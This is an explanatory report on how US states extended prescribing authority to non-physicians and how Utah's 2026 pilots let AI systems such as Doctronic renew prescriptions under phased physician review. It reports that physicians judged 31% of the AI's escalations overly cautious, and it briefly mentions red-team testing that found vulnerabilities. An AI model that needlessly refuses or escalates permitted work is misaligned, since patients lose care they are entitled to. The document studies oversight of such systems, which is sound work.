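# Lessons from non-physician prescribing authority for licensing delegated AI agents

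## Who may prescribe in the United States

A prescription is a licensed clinician's order allowing a pharmacist to dispense a drug the public cannot buy off the shelf. For most of the twentieth century physicians wrote nearly all American prescriptions, while dentists, podiatrists and veterinarians prescribed within their own fields. Since the 1960s state legislatures have extended the power, usually in part and in stages, to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, optometrists, pharmacists and, in a few states, psychologists. In January 2026 Utah began applying similar stages to AI systems that renew prescriptions, which makes this history relevant to how much an AI system may decide by itself.

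### State power, federal conditions

The legal power to order a prescription drug for a patient, called prescriptive authority, comes from state law. There is no federal prescribing licence. Each state defines the acts a licensed profession may perform, called its scope of practice, and decides whether they include prescribing. A nurse practitioner who moves from Idaho to Georgia loses the right to prescribe without a physician's involvement, even though her training, national certification and experience are the same.

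States rarely give non-physicians unrestricted prescribing authority. Many require a collaborative agreement, a written contract with a physician that sets what the non-physician may do and how the physician checks it. Some add a formulary, a list of drugs the non-physician may or may not prescribe. Others require a set number of hours or years of supervised practice before the non-physician may prescribe independently.

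At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs companies may sell and which of those need a prescription. Since 1951, federal law has required prescribers to hold a licence that covers the drug, but it leaves licensing to the states. The rules are tighter for controlled substances, which the federal government places in schedules because of their potential for abuse. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, so nobody may prescribe them in the ordinary way. Schedules II to V range from oxycodone to some cough syrups, and prescribers of these drugs also need a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency registers only people whose state already lets them prescribe such drugs, so registration cannot expand the authority the state gave them.

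### How the power spread

Nurses gave out strong drugs on their own judgement long before any state let them prescribe. Keeling's *Historical Perspectives on an Expanded Role for Nursing* describes the Frontier Nursing Service, which began work in 1925 in a mountainous Kentucky county with very few physicians. Its nurses carried morphine, codeine and quinine in their saddlebags and followed *Medical Routines*, a manual written by a committee of physicians. Under the 1928 edition, a nurse gave morphine for shock, in a dose that depended on the patient's weight, and codeine for pain in acute chest conditions, with small doses of morphine if the codeine failed. She judged how bad the pain was and chose the amount. On paper, she was carrying out a standing order, an instruction a physician writes for future patients they have not seen, rather than prescribing.

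In 1955 the American Nurses Association made that arrangement harder to defend by excluding diagnosis and prescription from its model definition of nursing. Ten years later Loretta Ford, a nursing professor, and Henry Silver, a paediatrician, started a programme in Colorado to train graduate nurses to care for healthy children and manage common childhood illnesses in rural clinics. Many families there could neither reach nor afford a doctor. Ford and Silver named the new role nurse practitioner and intended it to complement physicians, not replace them. Rural doctors mostly welcomed the help, according to Keeling, but medical associations defended the boundaries of their profession, and some nursing professors complained that the new practitioners were acting as junior doctors.

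According to Williams-Gregory's *Full Practice Authority*, Idaho was the first state to formally recognize nurse practitioners, in 1971. Around the same time, to work around its own 1955 definition of nursing, the nurses' association offered states a clause that let nurses perform additional acts under special conditions, even acts that might otherwise count as diagnosis or prescription. The clause left those conditions for others to define, and states have defined them differently ever since. *Issues at a Glance*, published by the American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP), a trade association that lobbies for the profession's independence, dates the resulting patchwork to the 1970s. Despite these differences, nurse practitioners now have authority to prescribe, including controlled substances, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia (AANP, 2025).

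The physician assistant also dates from 1965. Eugene Stead, who chaired the department of medicine at Duke University in North Carolina, enrolled four former Navy hospital corpsmen in a two-year course. Doctors were scarce, and the corpsmen had already learned a good deal of medicine in the Navy. Stead designed the job as an extension of the physician, and the law still reflects that. Colorado was the first state to allow prescribing. Its 1969 statute let child health associates, a kind of physician assistant whom Silver had begun to train, order some drugs under a physician's direction. Indiana was the last state to let physician assistants prescribe, in 2007. They can now prescribe in every state, but most states require them to have a formal relationship with a physician. North Dakota stopped requiring a written agreement for most of them in 2019, and a few other states have since loosened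 their requirements.

Optometrists, who test sight and fit lenses, cited convenience as much as a shortage of physicians when they argued for prescribing authority. A patient who came to them with an infected eye had to go to a physician to get drops. In 1971, Rhode Island let optometrists use drugs to examine the eye, including drops that widen the pupil. In 1976, West Virginia also let them treat eye disease with drugs. Every state and the District of Columbia now allows some treatment with drugs, but only for the eye and the structures around it.

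The argument for letting pharmacists prescribe was that they know drugs well and see many patients more often than the patients' doctors do. In 1979 Washington State let them start and adjust drugs under a written collaborative agreement with a physician. In 1986 Florida let them order drugs from a short formulary without such an agreement. Idaho has probably gone furthest. Since 2018 its pharmacists have prescribed for a range of minor conditions on their own authority. Nearly every state now allows some form of collaborative agreement. More than half also let pharmacists supply hormonal contraceptives without a doctor's order for each patient, some under a statewide protocol and some as prescribers in their own right.

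Psychologists gained prescribing authority later than the other professions in this section, and in fewer states. New Mexico let specially trained psychologists prescribe in 2002, citing a shortage of psychiatrists, especially outside its cities. Louisiana followed in 2004, Illinois in 2014, Iowa in 2016, Idaho in 2017, Colorado in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These psychologists may prescribe only drugs for mental disorders.

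The argument for letting each of the five professions prescribe was better access to care, but the range of drugs each can prescribe has followed the breadth of its training. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train as generalists, can prescribe nearly all drugs. The other three can prescribe only drugs for the conditions they already treated.

### Full, reduced and restricted practice

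Nurse practitioners can prescribe in every state, so the legal debate is about how much a physician must be involved. AANP sorts the states into three groups, defined in its *State Practice Environment*, and most writing on the subject uses its terms.

Under **full practice**, state law lets nurse practitioners examine patients, diagnose, order tests and manage treatment, including prescribing controlled substances, and only the state nursing board has authority over their licence. Idaho is an example. Under **reduced practice**, the state limits at least one of those elements, either by requiring a collaborative agreement throughout a nurse practitioner's career or by allowing her to do certain things only in certain settings. Pennsylvania is an example. Under **restricted practice**, nurse practitioners need career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another health provider,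 usually a physician. Georgia is an example, and physicians' authority there extends beyond prescribing. According to KFF's *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws*, a nurse practitioner in Georgia signs a death certificate under the authority of her collaborating physician.

In July 2026, 27 states and the District of Columbia gave nurse practitioners full practice authority, 12 states had reduced practice and 11 had restricted practice, according to Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026), which uses AANP's data.

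Because these definitions specify "career-long" oversight, a state can require every new nurse practitioner to work under physician oversight for years and still count as full practice, as long as the requirement ends. Eleven of the 27 full-practice states do this, according to AANP's *Research Snapshot* (2025), though Nevada's requirement covers only Schedule II drugs. In New York, the threshold is 3,600 hours of practice. The state's arrangement is temporary, and Dermatology Times' *New York Extends Nurse Practitioner Independent Practice Authority Through 2030* (2026) reports that it would have lapsed this summer if the governor had not signed an extension in May.

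Some states that have loosened their rules stay in the lower groups. CM&F Group's *NP Full Practice Authority in 2026* (2026), a roundup from an insurer, describes three of them:

- New Jersey in March 2026 freed nurse practitioners with more than 5,000 hours from their agreements, but only in primary care and behavioural health.
- Oklahoma lets those with 6,240 supervised hours prescribe without a physician's signature, up to Schedule III.
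- California releases its nurse practitioners in two steps, first inside settings such as hospitals and clinics and later anywhere.

In July, AANP still classified New Jersey as reduced practice and the other two as restricted. CM&F counts them as some form of full practice, for a total of about 30 states. Its post deserves some caution because at the end of June it still treated New York's extension as undecided. But the two sources differ mostly in how they score partial independence. Researchers have the same problem, and *Toward a Uniform Classification of Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Laws* (McMichael and Markowitz, 2020) proposed a common scheme for studies to use.

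The labels now affect federal funding. The Rural Health Transformation Program awards states points based on their colour on AANP's map, according to a speaker at NCSBN (2026), the national council of nursing boards. States can also earn points by promising to change their law. A trade association's classification therefore has some influence on public policy, which is one more reason to check what a label covers before relying on it.

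### Wisconsin's 2025 law

Until this year, Wisconsin was in the reduced group because it required nurse practitioners to have a collaborative relationship with a physician to practice, according to AANP's *State Policy Fact Sheet*. In 2022 and 2024, Governor Tony Evers vetoed bills to end this requirement. He signed a third, 2025 Wisconsin Act 17, in August 2025, and it took effect on 1 September 2026.

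The signed bill added a longer supervision requirement, limits on pain management and a ban on titles that might lead patients to mistake a nurse for a physician (Reynolds, 2026, *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians*). After those changes, the Wisconsin Medical Society, which had opposed the earlier bills, took a neutral position.

On 1 September the state automatically converted every existing nurse prescriber's credential into an advanced practice registered nurse licence, which covers nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives, clinical nurse specialists and nurse anaesthetists. The new licence does not by itself allow independent practice. To qualify for that under the nursing board's emergency rules, a nurse must first log 3,840 hours as a registered nurse, then another 3,840 in the advanced role with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each block must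 span at least 24 months. A nurse working 40 hours a week would need 96 weeks to log 3,840 hours, so the 24-month minimum adds little for full-time workers and mainly stops nurses from finishing sooner by working longer weeks. The applicant must also document the hours on an approved form, carry malpractice insurance, pay into the state's patient compensation fund and wait for the board's approval, which then appears on the licence. A nurse who practises independently without that approval may face discipline.

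Even an approved nurse may still need a physician. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, covers nurse practitioners' services only when they work in collaboration with one. Reynolds cites lawyers who say it is unclear whether Medicare will treat Wisconsin's new law as meeting that condition. Employers may also keep requiring an agreement with a physician. For a practice that depends on Medicare patients, the payment rule could matter more than the licensing rule.

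The Wisconsin Nurses Association called Wisconsin the 29th state with full practice authority, in a statement that WisPolitics carried. That number is correct if the District of Columbia counts as a state. By AANP's count, Wisconsin would be the 28th, assuming AANP reclassifies it as a full practice state.

### Why the comparison with AI has arisen

A delegated AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with legal or practical effect on someone else's behalf, such as sending an order or moving money, whereas a simple chatbot only offers advice. Bounded decision rights are the authority to decide without prior approval, within stated limits. An agent has such rights if it may renew one blood-pressure drug at an unchanged dose, but not if a doctor must sign the renewals it drafts. States have spent about sixty years granting this kind of limited authority to people who are not physicians,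 so prescribing law is an obvious place to look for a model. AI systems already take part in renewing prescriptions. In Utah they do so under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a time-limited contract that adjusts a state rule for one named AI product. Under such arrangements, a hard stop is a fixed rule that halts the AI system and passes the case to a person, and the agreement rate is the share of the system's decisions that reviewing clinicians endorse.

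### One blood-pressure renewal, from request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, at the same dose for three years and has a week of tablets left. Lisinopril is not a controlled substance, so prescribing it requires no federal registration. The patient taps "refill" in the pharmacy's app.

The pharmacy first checks the existing prescription. If the prescriber authorised refills and some remain, this is a refill in the strict sense, and it needs no new prescribing decision because the original order covers it. In most states that order stays valid for about a year. The pharmacist still decides whether to fill it. If no refills remain, the patient needs a renewal, which is a new authorisation, and the pharmacy sends a request to the clinic. Many states let the pharmacist dispense a short emergency supply when the prescriber can't be reached and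 a gap in treatment would do harm.

At the clinic, a nurse or medical assistant usually opens the request first. She checks when the patient last came in, the recent blood-pressure readings, and whether a blood test in the past year showed normal potassium and kidney function, since lisinopril can disturb both. In some clinics she must then pass the request on. In others, a standing order lets a nurse approve the renewal if every item is in order. The physician has decided in advance for all patients who fit the order's description, much as the Kentucky committee did with its manual. The renewal goes out under the physician's name, which makes the physician the prescriber of record, the licensed person whose name and licence a prescription carries.

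If the case does not fit a standing order, or the clinic has none, a prescriber decides. Physicians and nurse practitioners may do so in any state, though a nurse practitioner acts on her own licence in Idaho, within a collaborative agreement in Pennsylvania, and under a physician's delegation in Georgia. A physician assistant may also decide, in most states within whatever arrangement links him to a physician. A pharmacist may renew the drug if he has a collaborative agreement that covers blood pressure. An optometrist or a prescribing psychologist may not, because high blood pressure is outside their scope of practice. Whoever decides can renew the drug unchanged, change the dose, or hold the renewal until the patient comes in. Utah has begun to let AI systems make this decision.

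The order then goes back to the pharmacy, usually electronically. The patient's insurer may decline to pay, for instance because the request came too early, but this does not affect whether the sale is lawful, and the patient can pay cash. The pharmacist checks that the prescription is valid, that the dose makes sense, and that the drug does not conflict with the patient's other drugs. A potassium supplement that someone else prescribed last month would be a reason to call the clinic before filling the order. If she is not satisfied with the answer, she may refuse to dispense, whoever signed the order.

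## Testing new prescribers under a legal waiver

A legislature deciding whether to let a new group prescribe wants evidence that the group can do it safely, but nobody can gather that evidence while the law forbids the act. Under a waiver, the state lifts the ban for a few people at chosen sites for a limited time and collects data on what happens. Utah's agreements for AI systems are based on the same idea. California has run a waiver scheme for health workers since 1972, and the Defense Department ran a much smaller one for psychologists in the 1990s.

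### California's pilot law

In the early 1970s, so many groups asked California to recognise new health jobs that the state declared a moratorium on creating them by statute, according to the *Application Workbook for Pilot Projects* (2012) from OSHPD, the state's health planning office. Instead, the legislature set up what is now the Health Workforce Pilot Projects programme, which lets a group try out a new role before the law changes.

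Under the statute, reproduced in Justia's *2009 California Health and Safety Code* (2009), only a community hospital or clinic, a nonprofit educational institution, or a government agency engaged in health or education may apply to sponsor a project. A software company could not sponsor one, and an AI system could not be the trainee because the law defines a trainee as a person.

The application sets out the tasks, the number of trainees and supervisors, the kinds of patients, the safeguards and the plan for evaluation. State staff and outside consultants review it, and the licensing boards and professional associations receive copies. The agency then holds a public meeting, and sometimes a formal hearing, before its director decides. The state rarely refuses an application. Wides and Dower (2010), in *A Review of California Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development*, found five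 refusals among 171 applications. Sponsors withdrew another 45, most often because they could not meet the programme's rules. The average wait for approval was nine months through the 1980s and has been 18 months since 1990.

Once a project is approved, the waiver lets a trainee perform the approved services "notwithstanding any other provision of law", under a supervisor who must already have the skill and hold a California licence to use it. The law still holds both to the same standard of care as anyone legally qualified to do the work. Patients must be told that a trainee is treating them, they may refuse, and they do not assume the risk by consenting. Trainees also sign a form warning them that the law may never change, in which case they could not use their new skills once the project ended.

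Trainees must reach a minimum level of competence before they start work in the new role. The sponsor then checks their performance, their supervisors and their workplaces at least quarterly, and reports to the state. The reports include "unusual occurrences", which cover errors in care as well as complaints or praise from patients, pharmacists and colleagues. State evaluators also visit, on less than a day's notice if someone's safety is in question. The data are public, apart from patients' identities. Opponents may ask for the raw data and challenge the findings, and the agency must publish their objections.

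A project may normally last no longer than two training cycles and a 24-month supervised placement, but the state can extend one that is likely to improve access to good care. It has done so freely. For example, one project for dental hygienists ran from 1990 to 1998.

The agency sent the legislature an annual report from 1973 to 1991, with some gaps, and used it to recommend changes in the law. The report is no longer required, so sponsors probably have to do more to persuade lawmakers themselves.

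The *Health Workforce Pilot Projects Program Overview* from HCAI, the department that now runs the programme, counts 121 approved projects, of which 77 led to legislative change. That rate overstates the programme's success, because 40 of the 75 successes in Wides and Dower's earlier count contributed to a single update of the state's Nurse Practice Act in 1975, and many of them repeated the same project in different places. Half of all applications arrived before 1975, but the programme is still running. Granted AI, a grants directory, lists a public meeting in December 2025 on a project to let dental assistants give local anaesthesia.

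### California's prescribing pilots

The pilots needed a separate waiver for prescribing. In 1976 the state health department's lawyers advised that trainees could dispense drugs but not prescribe them, and a federal rule that year limited dispensing to people licensed to prescribe. Together, the advice and the rule blocked the pilots. In 1977 the legislature authorised ten projects in prescribing and dispensing: five for nurses, three for physician assistants and two for pharmacists. The projects started in 1978 and 1979 and ended by June 1983.

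Wides and Dower report very low error rates and encouraging accounts from the supervising physicians. The California Medical Association called the evaluation inadequate. That criticism has some merit, because much of the favorable evidence came from the people responsible for the trainees.

Physician assistants and pharmacists gained authority in 1983. Nurse practitioners, who had run more pilots than either group, waited until 1986, while the medical association's lobbyists outspent the nurses' by more than $200,000 a year. Even then, nurse practitioners needed a written agreement with a physician, and the law called what they did "furnishing" drugs, a term reached through political compromise. Wides and Dower conclude that good results alone have never been enough to change California law.

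### The abortion study

Project 171, the best documented of the California projects, tested a procedure rather than prescribing. Since 2002, California had let nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants provide abortions with drugs, but only physicians could perform aspiration abortions, which empty the uterus by suction. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) obtained a waiver to train those three professions to perform them.

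Weitz, Taylor and colleagues (2013), in *Safety of aspiration abortion performed by nurse practitioners, certified nurse midwives*, compared 5,812 procedures by physicians with 5,675 by the newly trained clinicians. This prospective, observational study followed patients forward from the procedure but did not assign them at random. The procedures took place between August 2007 and August 2011 at 22 sites belonging to four Planned Parenthood affiliates and Kaiser Permanente of Northern California, a large health system. Fernandez (2013), in the university's press release, reports that there were 40 trainees and nearly 100 physicians, who had an average of 14 years' experience.

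The researchers used a non-inferiority design, which tests whether the new group is worse by more than a margin set in advance, in this case two percentage points. They counted every complication in the four weeks after the procedure. A summary in a physician assistants' journal, *Abortion procedures by APRNs and Pas* (2014), reports 152 complications in total, with rates of 1.8% for the trainees and 0.9% for the physicians. On those figures, the difference is 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.3. The whole interval is below two points, so the trainees met the non-inferiority standard.

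The interval also lies entirely above zero, which means the trainees had more complications, about nine extra per 1,000 procedures. *Safety and acceptability of NPs, CNMs, and PAs as abortion providers*, a 2017 brief from the UCSF research group ANSIRH, overstates the result when it describes the study as having shown no significant differences in safety. The margin was also generous for a procedure this safe. The physicians' complication rate was 0.9%, and a trainee rate close to three times as high would have fallen just inside the margin. However, the study compared beginners with veterans, so some of the gap may reflect inexperience that would fade. Overall, the trainees had slightly worse results at a very safe procedure, by an amount the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Patients rated their care 9.4 out of 10 whoever performed the procedure.

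The paper appeared online in January 2013. Later that year the legislature passed AB 154, which let all three professions perform first-trimester aspiration abortions from 1 January 2014. This was quick compared with the nurse practitioners' campaign to prescribe. The Center for American Progress (2015), a liberal think tank that supported the change, credits coalition building and advocacy as well as the study.

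### The Pentagon's prescribing psychologists

In 1988 congressional negotiators, citing the importance of treating battle fatigue, told the Defense Department to train some military psychologists to prescribe drugs for mental conditions. No state let psychologists prescribe at the time, but military hospitals decide for themselves which treatments each clinician may give. The Psychopharmacology Demonstration Project began in August 1991 with four psychologists.

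The first class spent two years in lectures, about 1,400 hours, much of it alongside medical students, and a third year treating patients. Later classes had one year of lectures, about 700 hours, and one year of clinical work. Graduates then practised for a year under a psychiatrist's supervision. They could treat only patients aged 18 to 65 whose mental condition had no medical complications, and could prescribe only drugs on a formulary. Supervisors reviewed the charts of all patients on medication, and some required written approval before a graduate started or stopped a drug or changed a dose.

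Recruitment fell well short of the planned six per class. In all, 13 psychologists entered and 10 graduated. Of the other three, one left the military, one went to medical school and one was dissatisfied with the programme.

The Army hired the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology, a research society, as outside evaluator. Its panel of three psychiatrists and three psychologists made repeated site visits from 1992, reviewed charts and interviewed supervisors. The panel also examined the trainees each year. The final-year exam had a multiple-choice paper, an essay and an oral exam modelled on the one psychiatrists take. In spring 1998 the panel visited all ten graduates at their posts.

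The panel's final report, the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology's *DoD Prescribing Psychologists* (1998), was favorable. The panel found no adverse effects associated with any graduate's practice, and eight of the ten graduates were running or helping to run a clinic. It also recorded near-unanimous agreement that the graduates were weaker medically than psychiatrists. Judges put their medical knowledge between that of a third-year and a fourth-year medical student. The panel believed patients were safe because the graduates knew their own weaknesses and knew when to consult someone else.

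Some of the praise came from doctors who had initially opposed or questioned letting the graduates prescribe. One physician had resigned from a hospital committee after it let a graduate prescribe. A psychiatrist told to supervise another graduate had asked the American Medical Association whether doing so was ethical. Most of the doctors that government auditors later interviewed said the graduates' work had changed their minds.

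By then the project was over. Congress had ordered it to end by June 1997 and had asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), its audit agency, for a review. In GAO's *Defense Health Care* (1997), the auditors accepted that psychologists could learn to prescribe and had shown they could do it in military hospitals. But they saw "no reason to reinstate" the project, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

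- **Need.** The military already had more psychiatrists than its wartime plans called for. In 1996 the Navy needed 107 and had 144.
- **Cost.** The project cost about $6.1 million, or $610,000 per graduate. The evaluation contracts alone took $1.75 million.
- **Savings.** Consultants hired by the Pentagon had calculated that the training would pay for itself if graduates spent at least 92.6% of their remaining service working as prescribers. With GAO's higher estimate of training costs, the figure came to 101.85%, which is impossible.
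- **Management.** The department never defined the graduates' role, kept changing the curriculum and had not settled who should supervise them. Some graduates waited up to 14 months for permission to prescribe.

The College's panel assessed whether the graduates were safe, while GAO looked at whether the military needed them. Two years later, GAO's *Prescribing Psychologists* (1999) also examined quality of care and reported that supervisors and outside evaluators rated it good to excellent. By then, seven of the ten graduates worked independently. The graduates still cost about 7% more than the mix of psychologists and psychiatrists who would otherwise have done their work.

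Both sides of the later debate used this record to support their case. The American Psychiatric Association, which represents psychiatrists, issued a press release in 1997 calling the project "a major boondoggle" that might have put patients' care at risk. GAO's figures support the complaint about money, but GAO had not found that anyone was harmed. Psychologists seeking state prescribing laws have cited the clean safety record but said much less about the conditions behind it. The College's panel had heard many doubts, some from the graduates, about whether the results would hold outside military medicine, where psychologists and physicians work in teams. Nearly all the graduates thought the "short-cut" courses then offered to civilian psychologists were a bad idea. States began licensing psychologists to prescribe in 2002, with their own training requirements, so the ten graduates' record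 is only indirect evidence about today's prescribing psychologists.

### What these trials can and cannot show

Trials like these give good evidence that a few selected people can prescribe competently under close supervision. That is useful to a legislature that has heard one profession insist that another cannot do the work at all. The Pentagon project disproved the claim that nobody can prescribe psychiatric drugs safely without medical school.

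The Pentagon's trial is weaker evidence about later prescribers, because its trainees were volunteers who already had doctorates and clinical experience, and the military invested heavily in each of them. Once a state opens a role to everyone who completes a course, both the entrants and their training will be more ordinary. AI systems differ because the copy a state approves can be identical to the copy it tested, as long as the developer doesn't change the system. After a major update, the trial results would describe an earlier version of the product.

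Supervision also makes the results harder to interpret. When a psychiatrist reads every chart, a low error rate is partly the psychiatrist's work and doesn't by itself show that the trainee has good judgement. The trainee also knows that someone is checking. The panel's remark about consultation suggests that any such trial, including one of software, should track how often trainees ask for help and whether they ask about the right cases.

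Trials of this size are too small to detect most rare harms. If the ten psychologists had given drugs to 3,000 patients between them, a mistake that seriously injured one patient in 1,000 would still have had a 5% chance of never occurring. The abortion study was far larger but had the same problem. ANSIRH puts serious complications of first-trimester abortion below one in 1,000, so the trainees' 5,675 procedures would have produced about six at most. Detecting a doubling of that rate with reasonable confidence would take about 23,500 procedures in each group, roughly four times as many as the study had.

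An AI system that renews prescriptions could quickly reach enough patients to make rare harms easier to measure, provided someone follows up the patients. But its scale also makes those harms more dangerous. A nurse who misunderstands a drug interaction endangers her own patients, and the next nurse probably does not share the mistake. A flaw in a single AI product would affect every patient taking the same combination of drugs, at every clinic using the product, until somebody noticed. A trial at a few sites could easily include no patients taking that combination.

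## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah's waiver scheme has the same purpose as California's, but it tests products instead of people. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 149, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in Utah's Department of Commerce. The office can suspend a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI system, and it reports the results to legislators. Its earlier agreements covered a mental-health app for schools and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

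Utah made its first agreement on prescribing with Doctronic, which offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with its network of doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the agreement on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Four more health companies have since obtained agreements: Legion Health, Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness.

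### What an agreement covers

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant a waiver only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. Any company in any regulated field may apply, including the software companies that California's law excludes.

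Before anyone signs an agreement, clinicians from outside the office review the company's plan, and most applicants revise it several times. Proposals now also go to a working group of the state's Medical Licensing Board, which advises the division. The group did not exist when the state approved Doctronic, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested in April that it had learned of that agreement only afterwards.

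A first term may last up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two 12-month extensions. Doctronic's contract allows only one extension. The office published that contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, although all three parties had signed it. Its 12 months began with the last signature, on 24 October 2025, but the service launched more than ten weeks later, so Doctronic had little more than nine months of its first term to treat patients. The state seems to have noticed the problem, since the year in Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), starts on the day the product becomes available.

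Under an agreement, the division promises not to enforce certain rules against one company, for one product and one set of tasks, as long as the company keeps to the contract. The agreement does not license the AI system. In Doctronic's case, the suspended rules include the ban on unlicensed practice and parts of the telehealth law. The division also won't discipline a physician merely for being the prescriber of record. Patients keep their right to sue, the company must carry malpractice insurance or cover claims itself, and the office may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

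Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, said in an interview for ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that if Nolla is a medical device, it may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone uses it. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that Doctronic's system meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has not intervened, and according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), it has signalled that it does not plan to. The pilots therefore depend on the FDA not intervening, which a contract with Utah cannot guarantee.

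### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The patient described earlier has taken lisinopril for three years and has no refills left. Lisinopril is on Doctronic's formulary of about 190 drugs, so this patient can use the service instead of waiting for the clinic. The steps below come from the signed agreement.

First, the company must tell the patient that the service uses AI, how it will use the patient's data, and how to complain to the state. The patient acknowledges this and creates a free account. An outside firm then verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard for remote checks, partly to stop people from collecting the same drug through several accounts.

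Next, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, dose and name, and checks the name against the patient's verified identity. If it cannot do this, the process ends and the patient gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, the software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. This would catch, for example, a patient who still has the old bottle after a cardiologist doubled the dose last month.

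After these checks, the system starts the clinical interview by confirming how the patient takes the drug and what condition it treats. It then asks whether the drug is working and whether the patient has had the blood tests needed for it. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and supplements, and recent changes in health. If the patient mentions a new potassium supplement, the system has the information that the pharmacist had to catch in the earlier example.

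Doctronic's system can only renew an existing prescription unchanged, for 30, 60 or 90 days, or escalate the case to a physician. It may not handle controlled substances. It must escalate when the case is too complex, when the information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing problems. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

An approved renewal arrives at the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals of each drug, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

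### Three phases of review

The agreement loosens physicians' control in three phases. In phase one, which the contract set at the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, covering the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and physicians review every one afterwards. In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. The move to phase two is a larger step for patients than the move to phase three, because a mistaken renewal can now reach them before any physician has seen it, and later review can only shorten any harm.

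The office has since changed the rule for leaving phase one. According to its FAQ, the whole pilot used to advance once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions. Now each medication group advances separately after 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move. The FAQ does not define the groups, but the formulary sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If those are the groups, the full list would need at least 2,250 filled prescriptions to leave phase one. Blood-pressure drugs would probably leave long before glaucoma drops.

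The new rule replaces the contract's count of patients with a count of prescriptions, so someone who renews three drugs in the same group now counts three times. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle has said that many patients come back for a second or third drug.

The contract names the measures for each phase, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no passing score for any of them, and the new rule does not fix this weakness. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, objects that in Utah companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance after deployment. The office answers in its FAQ that companies may only propose benchmarks and that the state must approve them. Both are right about Doctronic, which proposed the phases that the state accepted. Outsiders have no published number they can use to check a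 decision to advance to the next phase.

Another concern is that phase one tracks the share of eligible requests that the system approves, and a company could treat a higher share as success. This fits poorly with the office's aim, which is the right one, of writing agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer requests.

### The first five months

Doctronic reports to the state every month on renewals, refusals, agreement rates, complaints and any harm it learns of. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received two of these reports and had heard of no serious safety incident from the company or the public. In cases where the system and a physician had disagreed, the company's analysis put the risk to the patient between none and "minor-to-moderate". An outside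 team found vulnerabilities when it tested the system by attacking it. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

In May the state published results for the first five months, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system advised renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review the advised renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. A second physician reviewed those remaining cases, and at least one of the two physicians supported renewal in 97% of all the advised renewals. Physicians endorsed 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious.

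Scaled up to 1,000 requests, the percentages look like this:

| What the system did | Requests | What the physicians thought |
|---|---|---|
| Advised renewal | 720 | First physician agreed with about 655; a second physician cleared about 43 of the other 65; about 22 remained in doubt |
| Escalated to a physician | 280 | About 193 escalations were appropriate; about 87 were overly cautious |

The 22 doubtful renewals matter most for the later phases. A physician can stop them in phase one, but in phase three they would go straight to the pharmacy, and a review of 5–10% of renewals would be expected to include only one or two of them. These renewals were not necessarily harmful, since the physicians were asking for more information and many of the patients might have needed the drug anyway. The overly cautious escalations take up patients' time and add to physicians' work, but they are the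 safer kind of error. The office said it welcomed caution in a new system and was not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more.

The 97% figure is biased somewhat in the system's favor. A second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 91% that the first approved. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is hard to assess for the same reason. Testing that would require two physicians to review the same cases independently, whatever the first one concluded.

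The published agreement rates come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs a high rate to advance. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should help. Doctronic's reviewers also judged whether renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the system did not ask about it in the right way, the physician would see the same incomplete file and could agree with the wrong decision.

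Neither news report gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the percentages. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

### Mello's criticisms

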